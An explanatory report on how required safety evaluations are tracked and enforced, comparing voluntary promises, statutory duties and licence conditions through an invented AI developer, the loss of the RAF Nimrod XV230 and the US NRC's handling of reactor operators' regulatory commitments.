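# Tracking and Enforcing Required Safety Evaluations: Voluntary Commitments and Licence Conditions

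## What makes a safety evaluation required, tracked and enforceable

A required safety evaluation is an analysis or test that an organisation must carry out by a stated date or before a stated step. Operators of chemical plants and nuclear reactors, aircraft makers, drug companies and developers of advanced AI systems all must carry out such evaluations. The duty may come from a law, a permit, or only the organisation's own announcement. For example, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a rule in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires plants that handle these chemicals to analyse what could go wrong in each process and update the analysis at least every five years.

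Evaluations tend to produce further work. For example, an engineer may find that a relief valve is too small, or a test may give a result nobody can explain. Once recorded, the problem is an open item, meaning a safety question, hazard or analysis that has not been resolved. An overdue evaluation is also an open item. Closure is the recorded decision, supported by evidence, that the item needs no more work.

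In many industries, evaluation results feed a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the usual process, described in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), the developer writes the case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and a board or regulator decides whether the system may go ahead. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument succeeds, so an open item, which may be a gap in the argument, matters a great deal.

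AI developers also publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. A framework covers every advanced system the company builds, while a safety case covers one system in one setting. A developer can follow its framework fully and still lack a safety case because, as Buhl and colleagues point out, a safety case must also justify the framework's thresholds.

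### The life of an open item

*Hazard Log* (2022), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's online safety guidance (ASEMS), sets out a procedure for tracking hazards in equipment projects. A hazard log is a running record of everything that could go wrong with a system. After someone enters a hazard, the project works out how it could lead to an accident and how bad that accident would be, then records what it will do to reduce the risk. Each measure has a named owner, such as the main contractor for a design change or the training authority for a topic that maintenance crews have to learn. Best practice is to keep the entry "open" until the project has confirmed that all the actions are complete, and then to cite the evidence in the closure entry.

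To protect the record, nobody may delete a hazard from the log. If a hazard turns out to be irrelevant, the log's administrator closes it and marks it as out of scope or not credible, with the reason. Only the administrator can add, edit or close entries, but everybody else with access can read them. A safety committee reviews outstanding entries, and auditors and regulators may inspect the log.

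The American chemical rule also requires employers to write a schedule for completing the actions that follow from a hazard analysis, and to keep the documented resolutions for as long as the process exists. The US military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, requires what it calls a closed-loop tracking system. According to slides from NDIA, a US defence industry association, the system's minimum contents include the status of each hazard and verification that its risk has gone down.

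An item can drop out of this process at several points, most obviously when an owner is missing. ASEMS notes that a hazard usually needs control measures of different types, so no single person below the overall authority owns the whole hazard. If only two of three measures have owners, the entry can show activity for years without being finished.

The list itself may also be easy to lose. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Management of Licensee Commitments* (2011) found that some project managers kept their own lists of reactor operators' commitments because the agency did not keep one, and warned that the information could be lost when an employee left.

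A recommendation can be closed on paper without being carried out, which is hard to spot because the record looks complete. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, lets employers resolve a recommendation from a chemical hazard analysis by accepting it, accepting it with changes, or rejecting it. According to the Louisiana Law Blog, a law firm's publication, resolving a recommendation and carrying it out are separate steps. At the end of 2016, a federal appeals court relied on this distinction when it threw out OSHA citations against an employer for failing to resolve findings in good time, some of them from analyses spread over a decade. As the blog reports the ruling, the employer had to address and resolve the findings, but the provisions OSHA relied on did not oblige it to fix the problems they described. Rejecting a recommendation for good reasons is a proper way to close it, but a status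 column shows the same word whether the problem was fixed or the recommendation was rejected.

Deadlines can also move. The chemical rule requires employers to complete actions "as soon as possible". OSHA's guidance, quoted by the Louisiana Law Blog, takes this to mean with all due speed, given the difficulty of the work, on a schedule the employer draws up. The employer can usually change that schedule, so an overdue action no longer counts as late once it has a new date.

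Finally, an organisation can start using the system while some items are still open. Under the defence procedure, projects are not to put equipment into operation until they have formally declared that its risks are as low as reasonably practicable. In exceptional cases, and under strict guidelines, they can make this declaration while some of the measures it relies on are incomplete.

### One missed deadline under four kinds of duty

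How much this matters to the organisation depends on the duty's legal standing. Larkfield, an invented company, runs a powerful AI model and must test every three months whether the model can break into computer networks. When the quarter ends at midnight on 30 June, Larkfield has finished four of its six tests, and the model is still serving customers.

Suppose first that the duty is a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law or licence obliges Larkfield to keep. The company wrote it and posted it on its website. On 1 July nothing happens, unless an outsider notices, and outsiders know only what Larkfield publishes. The company can finish in August, or change "every three months" to "regularly". The sanction is criticism, plus whatever customers and employees choose to do about it. (A law against misleading the public may still apply to what Larkfield says about its testing, which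 is a different duty from the duty to test.)

Now suppose Larkfield made the same promise in a letter that a regulator keeps on its official file. In US reactor regulation, a licensee's written promise of this kind is called a regulatory commitment. It is on the record but not legally binding. The NRC expects operators to honour these commitments in good faith. If an operator fails to, the agency can use a Notice of Deviation to ask for an explanation and a completion date. Operators may also change the date. The NRC (2013) instructs its staff to check whether the new date is acceptable, but they can reply as informally as by telephone, with a note to file. Under such a system, if Larkfield missed its deadline, it would get a letter on or after 1 July unless it had phoned in June to change the date.

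Under a statutory duty, a legislature, or an agency acting under its authority, requires every company with such a model to complete the tests each quarter. Larkfield cannot change the wording. On 1 July it is breaking the law, and the regulator can issue a notice of violation, seek a fine or go to court. But the regulator must first find out about the breach, and the model keeps running during the legal dispute. The wording of the duty also matters. A duty to "address" the tests, rather than complete them, would leave Larkfield considerable discretion, as the appeals ruling on chemical plants illustrates.

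The last possibility is a licence, which is official permission to do something that is unlawful without it. *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), published by Great Britain's nuclear safety regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains that a nuclear site licence must be in force before anyone uses a site there to install or operate a reactor. A licence condition is a requirement attached to the permission. A holder who breaks one breaks the law and can lose the licence. If quarterly testing were a condition of Larkfield's licence to run the model, the regulator could on 1 July fine the company, order changes, or suspend the licence and so halt its business.

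A licence condition is also harder to change. The NRC says the main difference between binding obligations and everything else on a reactor's file is that the operator generally cannot change an obligation without the agency's prior approval. A promise can become a binding obligation. *Enforcement of License Conditions in Material Licenses* records that two NRC offices agreed in 1983 to enforce commitments from licence applications once these had become conditions, unless compliance was itself unsafe. A company that wanted relief from a condition had to request an amendment.

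Not every duty belongs in a licence. The NRC (1998) set out a graded approach, in which the items that matter least to risk get the most flexible process for change. This is sensible because amendments take time for both the regulator and the licensee, and a regulator that has to approve every small correction has less attention for large ones. The danger is that a safety approval will rest on a non-binding commitment. NRC staff are not supposed to let this happen. If they need to rely on a commitment, they must first turn it into an obligation or put it into a licensing document that has formal controls on changes.

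### Five questions for any required evaluation

Larkfield ran the same tests and missed the same deadline each time, but the answers to five questions differed. Those questions can be asked about a real case in any industry.

1. Who wrote the duty? A company that drafts its own promise also chooses how vague to make it.
2. Who keeps the list of open items? If only the company has one, the regulator learns of a gap when the company mentions it.
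3. Who may change the duty or its date, and does anyone else have to agree?
4. Who checks that the work happened? Independent verification means a check by someone other than the party that owes the duty.
5. What happens on the day after the deadline?

The fifth question is the quickest way to start understanding an unfamiliar system. For Larkfield, the answers ranged from nothing, to a letter and a possible fine, to the possible loss of its permission to operate.

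### When compliance pays

Economists have a simple way to compare such sanctions. Let C be what it costs a firm to comply on time, including the cost of delay, let p be the chance that someone catches the firm if it does not, and let F be the penalty. The firm gains by complying when

C < p × F

Suppose finishing the last two tests by 30 June would have cost Larkfield $300,000 in staff and computing, and holding back a product while the tests ran would have cost another $1.7 million in sales. C is then $2 million. If the regulator catches one missed deadline in four, the penalty has to exceed $8 million for meeting the deadline to be cheaper than missing it. With a fine of $1 million, Larkfield saves $2 million by being late and expects to lose $250,000. Most of C in this example is sales lost to the delay, which are easy to forget when basing a fine on the price of the tests.

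Actual fines can be far smaller. In 2025 the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, took 71 escalated actions, the category for its more serious cases, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). Twelve of these carried proposed civil penalties, which totalled $203,400 and averaged just under $17,000. Reactor operators received 23 of the 71 actions but none of the penalties.

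By the formula alone, fines this small should have little effect on a company that owns a power station. But F may be much larger than the fines, because the NRC can also suspend or revoke a licence, and even a small chance of losing a reactor is expensive. The agency itself regards the large share of violation notices without a fine as a good sign, because in its view most licensees are finding and correcting their violations themselves. We cannot tell from the totals which explanation is right, and both may be.

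The formula also omits some pressures on firms. A firm with a reputation for skipping tests may lose customers or insurers whether or not a regulator acts. Its staff may object, resign or talk to a journalist. Engineers and doctors have professional norms about what they will sign, and many would refuse to certify an unfinished test whatever the fine. These pressures can lead a firm to keep a voluntary promise even where F is zero in law, though they are weaker when outsiders cannot see that a deadline has been missed. The formula also assumes that the firm makes a decision. A firm that has forgotten an open item has not weighed C against anything, and a bigger fine will help only if it leads the firm to keep a better list.

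A hold point is a step that may not begin until a named party has accepted the required evidence. In ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023), that party is the regulator, and the licensee may not go past the point until ONR releases it. When a requirement is enforced by a fine, the firm can proceed without the evaluation, and the regulator then has to find the breach, prove it and defend the penalty. A hold point makes the firm wait until the evaluation is done, so skipping the evaluation saves no time. The regulator also does not have to detect a missing document, because it is already waiting for it.

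A firm could still proceed past a hold point without permission, so the hold point's legal force matters. When ONR sets a hold point using powers in the licence conditions, ignoring it is a criminal offence. Other hold points rest on the licensee's own administrative arrangements and have no statutory basis, although ONR can use its formal powers if the licensee disregards them.

It also matters who decides that a facility may start. Under the American chemical rule, a new facility may not introduce hazardous chemicals until the employer's own review has confirmed that the recommendations from its hazard analysis are "resolved or implemented". OSHA has also said, in a passage the Louisiana Law Blog quotes, that completing all the recommendations before startup may not be necessary in every case.

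Larkfield poses a further difficulty because its model is already running, so there is no next step for which the regulator can withhold permission. The regulator would have to create one, for instance by letting permission lapse at the end of each quarter unless it has accepted the new results. That would give the company a strong reason to meet the 30 June deadline, but it would also make continued operation depend on how quickly the regulator reviewed the results. ONR typically advises licensees to allow three months for a permission. At that pace, approval for one quarter's tests would arrive as the next quarter's fell due.

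## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case delivered with its hazards still open

The Royal Air Force (RAF) flew the Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft derived from the De Havilland Comet airliner, for about forty years. When new regulations made safety cases mandatory for British military aircraft in September 2002, the oldest Nimrod had been in service for almost 33 years. Like Larkfield's model, the Nimrod was already in use when the evaluation fell due, so nobody could delay its first flight until the evidence was ready.

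That oldest aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod safety case from the year before had an entry for a catastrophic fire involving the same hot-air duct.

The government appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister known for his work in aviation, to examine the wider causes. His report, *The Nimrod Review*, went before Parliament in October 2009. In its executive summary (reprinted by the training company Parallel as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*), he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have prevented the loss.

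### The fire

Eleven minutes after XV230 refuelled in the air, its crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor, according to *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance. Within a minute the fire had breached the pressure hull. The crew turned towards Kandahar and declared an emergency, but made their last radio contact five minutes after the first warning. Shortly afterwards a Harrier pilot flying above them reported that the Nimrod had exploded.

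Haddon-Cave thought the fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling. The fuel collected in a compartment low in the fuselage and touched a duct carrying very hot air. The crew could not reach the compartment, which had no automatic fire suppression.

Manufacturers had created this arrangement in stages. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added a cooling pack to it in about 1979 and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The flaw was at least a decade old when work on the safety case began in 2001, and anyone who looked closely at that compartment could have found it. At the inquest, George Baber, the RAF officer in charge of the project, called having fuel couplings beside a hot-air pipe a "fundamental design flaw", as Elizabeth Clifford-Marsh reported for Army Technology.

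### How the hazards stayed open

Three organisations worked on the safety case. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, which managed the aircraft and was BAE's customer, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Aerossurance puts the cost at £400,000.

BAE was supposed to assess the hazards and give evidence that the measures against them worked. Haddon-Cave found that BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for "further work". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot-air duct, carried both labels, so adding the percentages would overstate the share left unresolved, though that share was still very large.

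BAE presented the work to its customer at handover meetings in 2004. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that the task was complete, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

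The customer's project team could have discovered the problem by reading BAE's reports carefully, but it did not do so or check the work in any other way. It had given the job to a relatively junior person with too little supervision. It also did not follow its own safety management plan, and it failed to appoint a proper independent safety adviser to audit the result. The team did not involve the people who flew and repaired the aircraft, and very few people at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, knew that the safety case existed.

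QinetiQ's checking was weaker still. It never clarified its role, and it sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical handover meeting. It then signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports, which Haddon-Cave found contrary to the relevant regulations and standards. QinetiQ was a separate company, but it knew only what BAE had told it, so its approval added no information and gave the Nimrod independent verification only on paper.

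After the handover the project team dealt with the outstanding hazards itself, by grading how serious each one was. It graded H73 "Tolerable". Baber told the inquest that the team had rated an explosion in the compartment "improbable", and that a higher rating would have led to further action. In November 2004 a duct of the same kind had ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call", but the fleet continued to fly with the hazard in place.

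Haddon-Cave's report described BAE as "a company in denial" throughout his review, according to *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*, a press account preserved by News Sniffer. In *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, BAE apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures.

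### What a better register would have changed

BAE had correctly recorded H73, the most important entry on the hazard list, as open, but nobody was clearly responsible for acting on it. BAE had recommended further work without saying much about what it involved, QinetiQ had not settled its own role, and the project team had delegated the whole task downwards.

A better register, with the named owners and review committee that the ministry now asks for in its guidance, would have helped a good deal with this confusion. A running total of open hazards would also have made it hard for BAE to present the job as finished, provided the project team could see the list directly. A rule against signing the safety case while serious hazards remained open would have made the handover a hold point.

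It is less clear that a register would have caught the later mistake. Once the team had graded H73 as "Tolerable", even a well-kept log would have shown a hazard already assessed and accepted. A demand for evidence might have exposed how little there was, but somebody would still have had to read the entry and challenge it. In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the Review, Haddon-Cave points to a lack of monitoring of fuel-leak trends and of analysis of past duct failures. Without such work, "improbable" was not much better than a guess.

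Most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was real evidence, but it was weaker than it looked. The permanent refuelling equipment had been on the aircraft for only about half that time, the RAF was flying the fleet harder from the late 1990s, and the parts were ageing. A safety case also rests on the opposite presumption. No hazard register would have fixed this, because people who already believe that an aircraft is safe tend to grade its hazards as improbable whatever form they are filling in.

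A better register would not have removed the pressure of money and time either. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had rushed the work and cut corners. The ministry's equipment support organisation was trying to cut its output costs by 20% in about five years. The project team had to make its share of those savings while supporting operations in Iraq and Afghanistan and keeping old aircraft flying because their replacement was late. Baber said that he felt "abandoned" when a reorganisation removed the tier of senior officers above him that dealt with airworthiness. In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, Haddon-Cave accepts that these pressures partly explain, but do not excuse, the personal failures of Baber and a colleague. A visible backlog might have given Baber a stronger case for more staff, but his superiors were judging people largely on savings.

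The late replacement also complicates the claim that a good safety case would have prevented the accident. Haddon-Cave judged that, without the delays, XV230 would probably have left service before September 2006. Both claims can be true, since removing any one of several causes can prevent an accident, and the safety case would have cost the least to fix.

### The safety case as a paper exercise

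A safety case becomes a paper exercise when people write it to satisfy a requirement and nobody uses it to learn about the system or change it. Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety". He thought it worse than wasteful, because people may stop looking for danger when they have a thick document that describes the equipment as safe.

Haddon-Cave treats the Nimrod as one example of a wider problem, and lists a dozen shortcomings of British military safety cases. Consultants wrote at great length to justify their invoices, often without having visited the aircraft or vehicle. In some firms secretaries prepared the documents, which followed the same format each time. Trivial hazards received as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked that the process had been followed, but seldom asked whether the argument was sound.

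Lord Cullen had heard much the same about railways in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, which reported in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod safety case began. One witness, a former railway inspector, told him that auditors followed paperwork when they should have checked what was happening on the ground. Another said that using outside consultants to write safety cases was completely ineffective.

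Hazard logs can make the problem worse. Tim Kelly, a safety engineering researcher at the University of York whose work Haddon-Cave recommends, warns about safety cases that claim every identified hazard has been acceptably mitigated and refer the reader to the log for proof, when the log entries don't fully support that claim. The argument then depends on the log, and looks complete because the log exists. Kelly and his colleague John McDermid also advised against arguing that a system is safe. They preferred to claim that its risks are under control and to list the exceptions. An author who follows this advice has to show the open items to the person who signs the safety case.

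Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases. He called them invaluable when used properly, and most of his proposals concern who should write them and how long they should be.

### An independent regulator and a shorter document

In *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, a speech published by the judiciary, Haddon-Cave said that he had made 84 recommendations and that the government had accepted almost all of them. The largest change was an independent airworthiness authority. Before the accident, the project team that had to find savings also accepted the safety case. In December 2009 the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told the House of Commons how the ministry would change this (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). The Military Aviation Authority began work in April 2010 and issued its own regulations in August 2011.

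Haddon-Cave wanted one concise "Risk Case" for each type of aircraft, with a single risk register behind it. The new name was meant to remind people that they were managing risk and should not assume safety. The regulator and the armed services would write these cases themselves, with a major role for front-line crews and maintainers. He also recommended clearly identified "duty holders" in the front-line commands, which would make someone among the people exposed to a risk responsible for it.

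As part of this plan, he proposed that the regulator should own the Risk Case. This is in tension with his emphasis on independence, because a regulator that owns a safety argument is poorly placed to reject it.

The new name did not last. The Military Aviation Authority's manual on the subject, *MASSC Issue 3*, still uses the term "safety cases", but it devotes a chapter to common pitfalls, with the Nimrod as its example. The Office for Nuclear Regulation has added an appendix on the Nimrod shortcomings to its own safety case guide.

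Evidence on whether the reforms worked is thin. The consultancy Aerossurance notes that in 2016 the RAF stopped flying its six Sentry radar aircraft after an inspection found major problems with electrical wiring. Speakers at a 2017 seminar discussed fire-prone insulation that was still on the Sentry 18 years after a fatal airliner fire had shown its dangers. Aerossurance thought this raised doubts about progress since 2006, though it also praised the steps that a new airworthiness official had taken. Grounding a fleet can also be a sign that a safety system works, and nobody grounded the Nimrods after the duct rupture in 2004. A regulator can do little about funding, however. Trevor Taylor, a defence academic, observed in *Two major reports on UK defence acquisition, two contrasting visions of reform* that Haddon-Cave and a separate review of defence purchasing both recognised that the ministry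 had committed itself to more than its budget could cover.

### When the decline began

Haddon-Cave traced the weakening of airworthiness management to the Strategic Defence Review of 1998 and the cuts that followed. *The validity of the Nimrod Review*, an unsigned and self-published web page, argues that the failures go back to an RAF supply policy of 1987, which took effect in January 1988, and that internal audits warned senior officials about the results throughout the 1990s. It also says that Haddon-Cave received this evidence and left it out.

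These charges are serious but weakly supported. The author asserts most of the evidence without reproducing it, and the document attached to the page is an airworthiness report from 1998. On a related page, *Airworthiness delegation*, the author mentions a submission to an inquiry into an earlier RAF crash. This suggests a long-running dispute with the ministry and perhaps inside knowledge.

Haddon-Cave quotes the 1998 report's warning about shrinking resources and growing demands, and records that officials dismissed it as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". He thought they were wrong to dismiss it. His account of the design flaws begins in 1969.

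However, his own chapter partly supports the critic on the date. The 1998 team reported low staffing and declining experience, and said its findings matched those of safety visits to RAF Kinloss over the previous two years. Cuts made after the Strategic Defence Review cannot have caused problems that inspectors had already seen. His terms of reference ran from 1979, so earlier policy was within his remit. Most likely, the cuts made an existing decline worse, but it remains unproven whether a deliberate policy of 1987 started that decline.

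The earlier date would matter most for judging Baber. Haddon-Cave dates the requirement for a safety case to September 2002, but the critic says regulations already required a continuous one for the Nimrod, which Baber should have inherited when he took over. If the critic is right, the evaluation was years overdue before BAE started work, and Baber had at least commissioned one when his predecessors had not.

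## US nuclear reactors: promises to the regulator beside binding requirements

After the Nimrod fire, Britain gave its military aircraft a safety regulator separate from the people who needed them to fly. American civil reactors have had a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), since 1975. The NRC licenses every commercial power reactor in the country, stations inspectors at the plants and can order a reactor to shut down. Yet in 2007 one of its inspections found that an operator had never completed safety work it promised in 1979.

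A regulatory commitment is a promise that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects an operator to honour but cannot enforce as law. Reactor files contain thousands of these alongside binding requirements, and how easily an operator can drop a safety action depends on whether it is recorded as a commitment or a requirement.

### Three layers of a reactor's file

Obligations, which have the most force, include the NRC's rules and orders, and the licence with its conditions and technical specifications. Technical specifications are operating limits, such as how long an emergency diesel generator may be out of service before the reactor must shut down. To change anything in the licence, the operator must apply for an amendment under 10 CFR 50.90 and wait for approval.

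The Updated Final Safety Analysis Report describes the plant and the analyses that show it is safe. The operator can change what the report describes without asking the regulator first if the change passes a screening under 10 CFR 50.59. Engineers answer eight questions, including whether the change would more than minimally raise the chance of an accident, whether it could create a new type of accident, and whether it departs from the calculation methods in the report. If any answer is yes, the operator needs a licence amendment.

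Regulatory commitments have the least force. Operators usually make them when requesting something from the NRC or answering an NRC letter about a problem that affects many plants. The NRC Office of the Inspector General cites an operator that wanted temporary relief from a requirement on its emergency generators. In return, the operator promised to keep at least 25,000 gallons of usable fuel for each generator, more than the normal minimum, while the relief lasted. Operators and NRC staff estimated that each plant makes between three and ten commitments a year.

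| Part of the file | How the operator can change it | Usual response to a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation (rule, order, licence condition, technical specification) | Only with the NRC's prior approval | Notice of Violation, with a fine or order possible |
| Safety analysis report | Alone, if the change passes the 10 CFR 50.59 screening | Notice of Violation for skipping or misapplying the screening |
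| Regulatory commitment | Alone, under its own procedure | Notice of Deviation |

The procedure for changing commitments comes from the industry. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which represents nuclear companies on policy, wrote a guide that the NRC staff judged acceptable in 1995. *Staff and Industry Activities Pertaining to the Management of Commitments* (NRC, 1998), a report to the agency's commissioners, describes how the staff then tried out revised methods and audited operators' programmes. NEI produced a new version, NEI 99-04, which the NRC accepted in a notice to all reactor operators (NRC, 2000).

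Under NEI 99-04, an operator that wants to change or drop a commitment works through a flowchart. If the change matters to safety, or the NRC relied on the original commitment, the operator is supposed to tell the agency. It can report lesser changes periodically or record them only in its own files. The weakness is that the operator judges how much the change matters, and if it judges wrongly, the NRC may not learn of the change until somebody happens to pick it for an audit.

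### Violations and deviations

A Notice of Violation identifies a legal requirement and describes how the operator broke it. Larkfield would have received a Notice of Deviation for breaking a promise recorded in the regulator's files, and that notice carries no fine.

The wording is correspondingly mild. In the NRC's *Notice of Deviation* (1979), inspectors told an operator that "it appears" one of its activities had not conformed with its commitments. The operator had promised to follow a standard that calls for tags on critical valves and switches during cleaning, so that nobody operates them by accident. Its procedure for flushing one system did not require the tags. (This was a different promise from the one that went missing until 2007.)

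Deviation notices are also rare. NRC staff told the auditors in 2011 that the agency had issued none for an unfulfilled commitment since 2007. Operators may have been keeping almost all their commitments, or the NRC may have been missing the broken ones. The notices alone don't show which, because the agency can issue one only for a commitment it has kept track of.

An operator that falsely tells the NRC that promised work is finished may break 10 CFR 50.9, which requires information given to the agency to be complete and accurate. The NRC reminds its staff of this rule in their instructions on commitments. The agency can also issue an order if a missed commitment has left a plant unsafe. These powers give a commitment some backing, but the NRC has to notice a problem before it can use them.

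### What the auditors found in 2011

Between October 2010 and May 2011 the NRC Office of the Inspector General interviewed 54 NRC staff about commitments, as well as people from the industry and a public interest group. Its auditors read 88 earlier reports on operators' commitment programmes and watched NRC staff carry out three new reviews.

Since 2003 the NRC had required a review of this kind at each plant every three years. The plant's project manager, the headquarters official who handles its licensing, was supposed to sample the operator's commitments and check that the operator had carried them out. The NRC had no central list of commitments, so project managers sampled from whatever records they could find. Of 20 whom the auditors asked, 40% searched only the agency's document archive and 20% used only lists they had made themselves. Another 25% combined the two, and 15% combined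 the archive with commitments supplied by the operator.

In one review the auditors watched, the NRC had overlooked a whole year's commitments. When the auditors pointed this out, the project manager saw no need to add any of them to the sample because the operator did its own internal audits, even though the NRC's review is meant to verify the operator's work independently.

Staff also disagreed about what checking involved. About half of the project managers said they would not physically check whether an operator had done the work, while every branch chief interviewed thought they should. One manager stopped once the record showed that a commitment was complete. Another also asked for the supporting documents and checked whether the operator had changed all the related procedures.

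People also disagreed about what "commitment" meant. The auditors asked 33 people from the agency, the industry and public interest groups whether the NRC could enforce commitments, and 24% thought it could. Some staff distinguished "big C" from "small c" commitments but contradicted each other about which was which. More than half of the 54 staff regarded a commitment as a low-level promise, and seven used phrases such as "gentleman's agreement" or "icing on the cake".

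A more worrying disagreement concerned the agency's own decisions. Eight of 30 NRC staff (27%) said that a regulatory decision, such as approving a licence amendment, could rest on a commitment, contrary to the agency's position. The groups were small, but even eight officials who misunderstand this rule can approve many amendments.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, complained in *NRC Doesn't Know the Meaning of Commitment* that the agency had neither defined "commitment" in its procedures nor trained its workers on the term. That overstates the case, since the NRC had accepted the industry guide and its definition in 2000. The group's stronger point was that the agency's regulations count written commitments as part of a plant's "current licensing basis". One branch chief had concluded from this that commitments must be enforceable. The mistake is understandable, because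 the licensing basis contains both binding requirements and non-binding promises.

### Approvals that rested on promises

NRC managers told the agency's Office of the Inspector General that staff should not rely on commitments when making decisions, but the managers did not know that some staff had been doing so. The auditors found three examples.

In the case of Commitment A, an operator wanted to change its technical specifications on calibrating the equipment that monitors reactor power. The NRC wrote in its approval letter that it had based its decision on the operator's commitment. The branch chief at the time said the agency might have issued an order if the operator had not kept that commitment.

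In Commitment B, after an evaluation connected with a power increase, an operator promised to run its reactor at a lower power level than its licence allowed. NRC managers involved in the approval agreed that they could imagine a safety problem if the operator ignored the promise. But the operator could legally have raised power to the licensed level. An NRC lawyer later confirmed that the agency should have used a licence amendment instead.

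Commitment C concerned an operator that wanted a licence amendment allowing it to leave its diesel generators out of service for longer. Two NRC staff members, one of them a lawyer, said a promise to modify a circuit breaker was necessary for the amendment.

The auditors had not searched systematically for such cases, so they could not say how many more there were. Neither could the NRC.

When approving an amendment, agency staff could give a commitment more weight without making it a licence condition by requiring the operator to write it into its safety analysis report. Any later change to the commitment then had to pass the 10 CFR 50.59 screening. But more than 40% of the licensing staff the auditors asked said that their branch did not do this and that they knew of no other branch that did.

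The auditors used the 1979 promise to show what can happen without a list. They described it as significant to safety, but did not name the plant or say what the work was. The operator had left the work unfinished for about 28 years when an NRC inspection found the lapse and the agency issued a Notice of Deviation. If the NRC had kept a list of promises with due dates, anyone who checked it would have seen the lapse decades earlier.

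### The five recommendations and how they closed

The auditors asked the NRC to do five things:

1. Tell project managers where to find the commitments from which they draw a sample.
2. Set out how thoroughly they should check them.
3. Train everyone who reviews commitments in what the term means.
4. Find out how many commitments were significant to safety or had been necessary for an approval.
5. Depending on the answer, build a tool to track the status of those commitments.

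The agency generally agreed and settled the first three with little trouble. It issued new guidance, revised its staff instructions in September 2012 and had an online course ready a year later. The last two took longer.

For the fourth, NRC staff proposed to look for misused commitments within the three-yearly reviews, which cover at least ten commitments at each plant. *Status of Recommendations* (2012), from the NRC Office of the Inspector General, records their argument that checking every commitment would take too long. They said that each of the 104 operating reactors had several hundred commitments, and that judging one could take several hours because someone had to find and read the documents behind it. If a reactor had 300 commitments and each took three hours, the work would take 900 hours, 15 times the 60 that the NRC allows for a normal review.

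The staff were right about the cost, but a sample of ten would probably miss rare misuse. If three of those 300 commitments had been misused, a random sample of ten would include at least one of them only about one time in ten. The auditors accepted the plan after the NRC strengthened it. Project managers would now ask the operator for its full list of open commitments, however old, and check the titles for signs of trouble. They would also read every safety evaluation the NRC had issued for the plant's amendments and exemptions in the previous three years.

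The reviews issued over the next nine months found no misused commitments, but a later review of the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania found six. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Status of Recommendations* (2013), NRC staff had relied on all six in April 2011 when they approved a power increase and changes to a backup shutdown system. The auditors were still doing their interviews that month. The operator had carried out the promised work, so the agency took no further action.

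The staff concluded that misuse was "not pervasive" and decided against a tracking database, arguing that it would be impractical to record everything that every operator had promised. They cited the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi, whose operator had entered more than 36,000 items in its own system over the years and was tracking about 5,300 of them as regulatory commitments.

However, only 77 of Grand Gulf's 5,300 commitments were open action items. A central list of unfinished promises would have needed 77 entries for that plant, plus perhaps ten new ones a year. The operator was also tracking about 900 items that required continuing compliance, which would be harder to monitor. The NRC's staff had been asking whether the agency was misusing commitments, and answering that requires reading old files. But to avoid forgetting a promise, as it did with the one from 1979, the agency mainly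 needs to know which promises are still open.

The Inspector General closed the fifth recommendation in November 2013, after the NRC had agreed to open a numbered tracking task whenever a review found a misused commitment that still needed work. The auditors thought this met their intent. They had made the recommendation conditional on what the NRC found, and had said in 2011 that better reviews and training might make a tracking system unnecessary. So the closure was legitimate, although the operators still kept the list of promises.

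### Why the NRC keeps promises it cannot enforce

The NRC has considered several times whether to keep non-binding commitments and has decided each time to keep them. Its reasons, given in its staff instructions, are that commitments add flexibility, make licensing more efficient and keep information moving between operators and the agency. It thinks these advantages usually outweigh the lack of legal force.

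The promise of extra generator fuel, for example, was meant to last only as long as a temporary exemption, and a licence amendment can take many months. An operator may also find, after a few years, that a promised inspection achieves nothing and that staff time would be better used elsewhere. If undoing every such promise required an amendment, operators would have good reason to promise the NRC as little as possible.

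The auditors did not dispute any of this. They called commitments a valuable tool and never proposed abolishing them. They objected to using a commitment where plant safety or the NRC's approval depended on it. Flexibility lets the operator change its mind, which under Commitment B meant it was free to raise the reactor's power. The NRC accepts that commitments should not be used this way, so the disagreement was over how often staff ignored that principle and how much effort to spend finding out.

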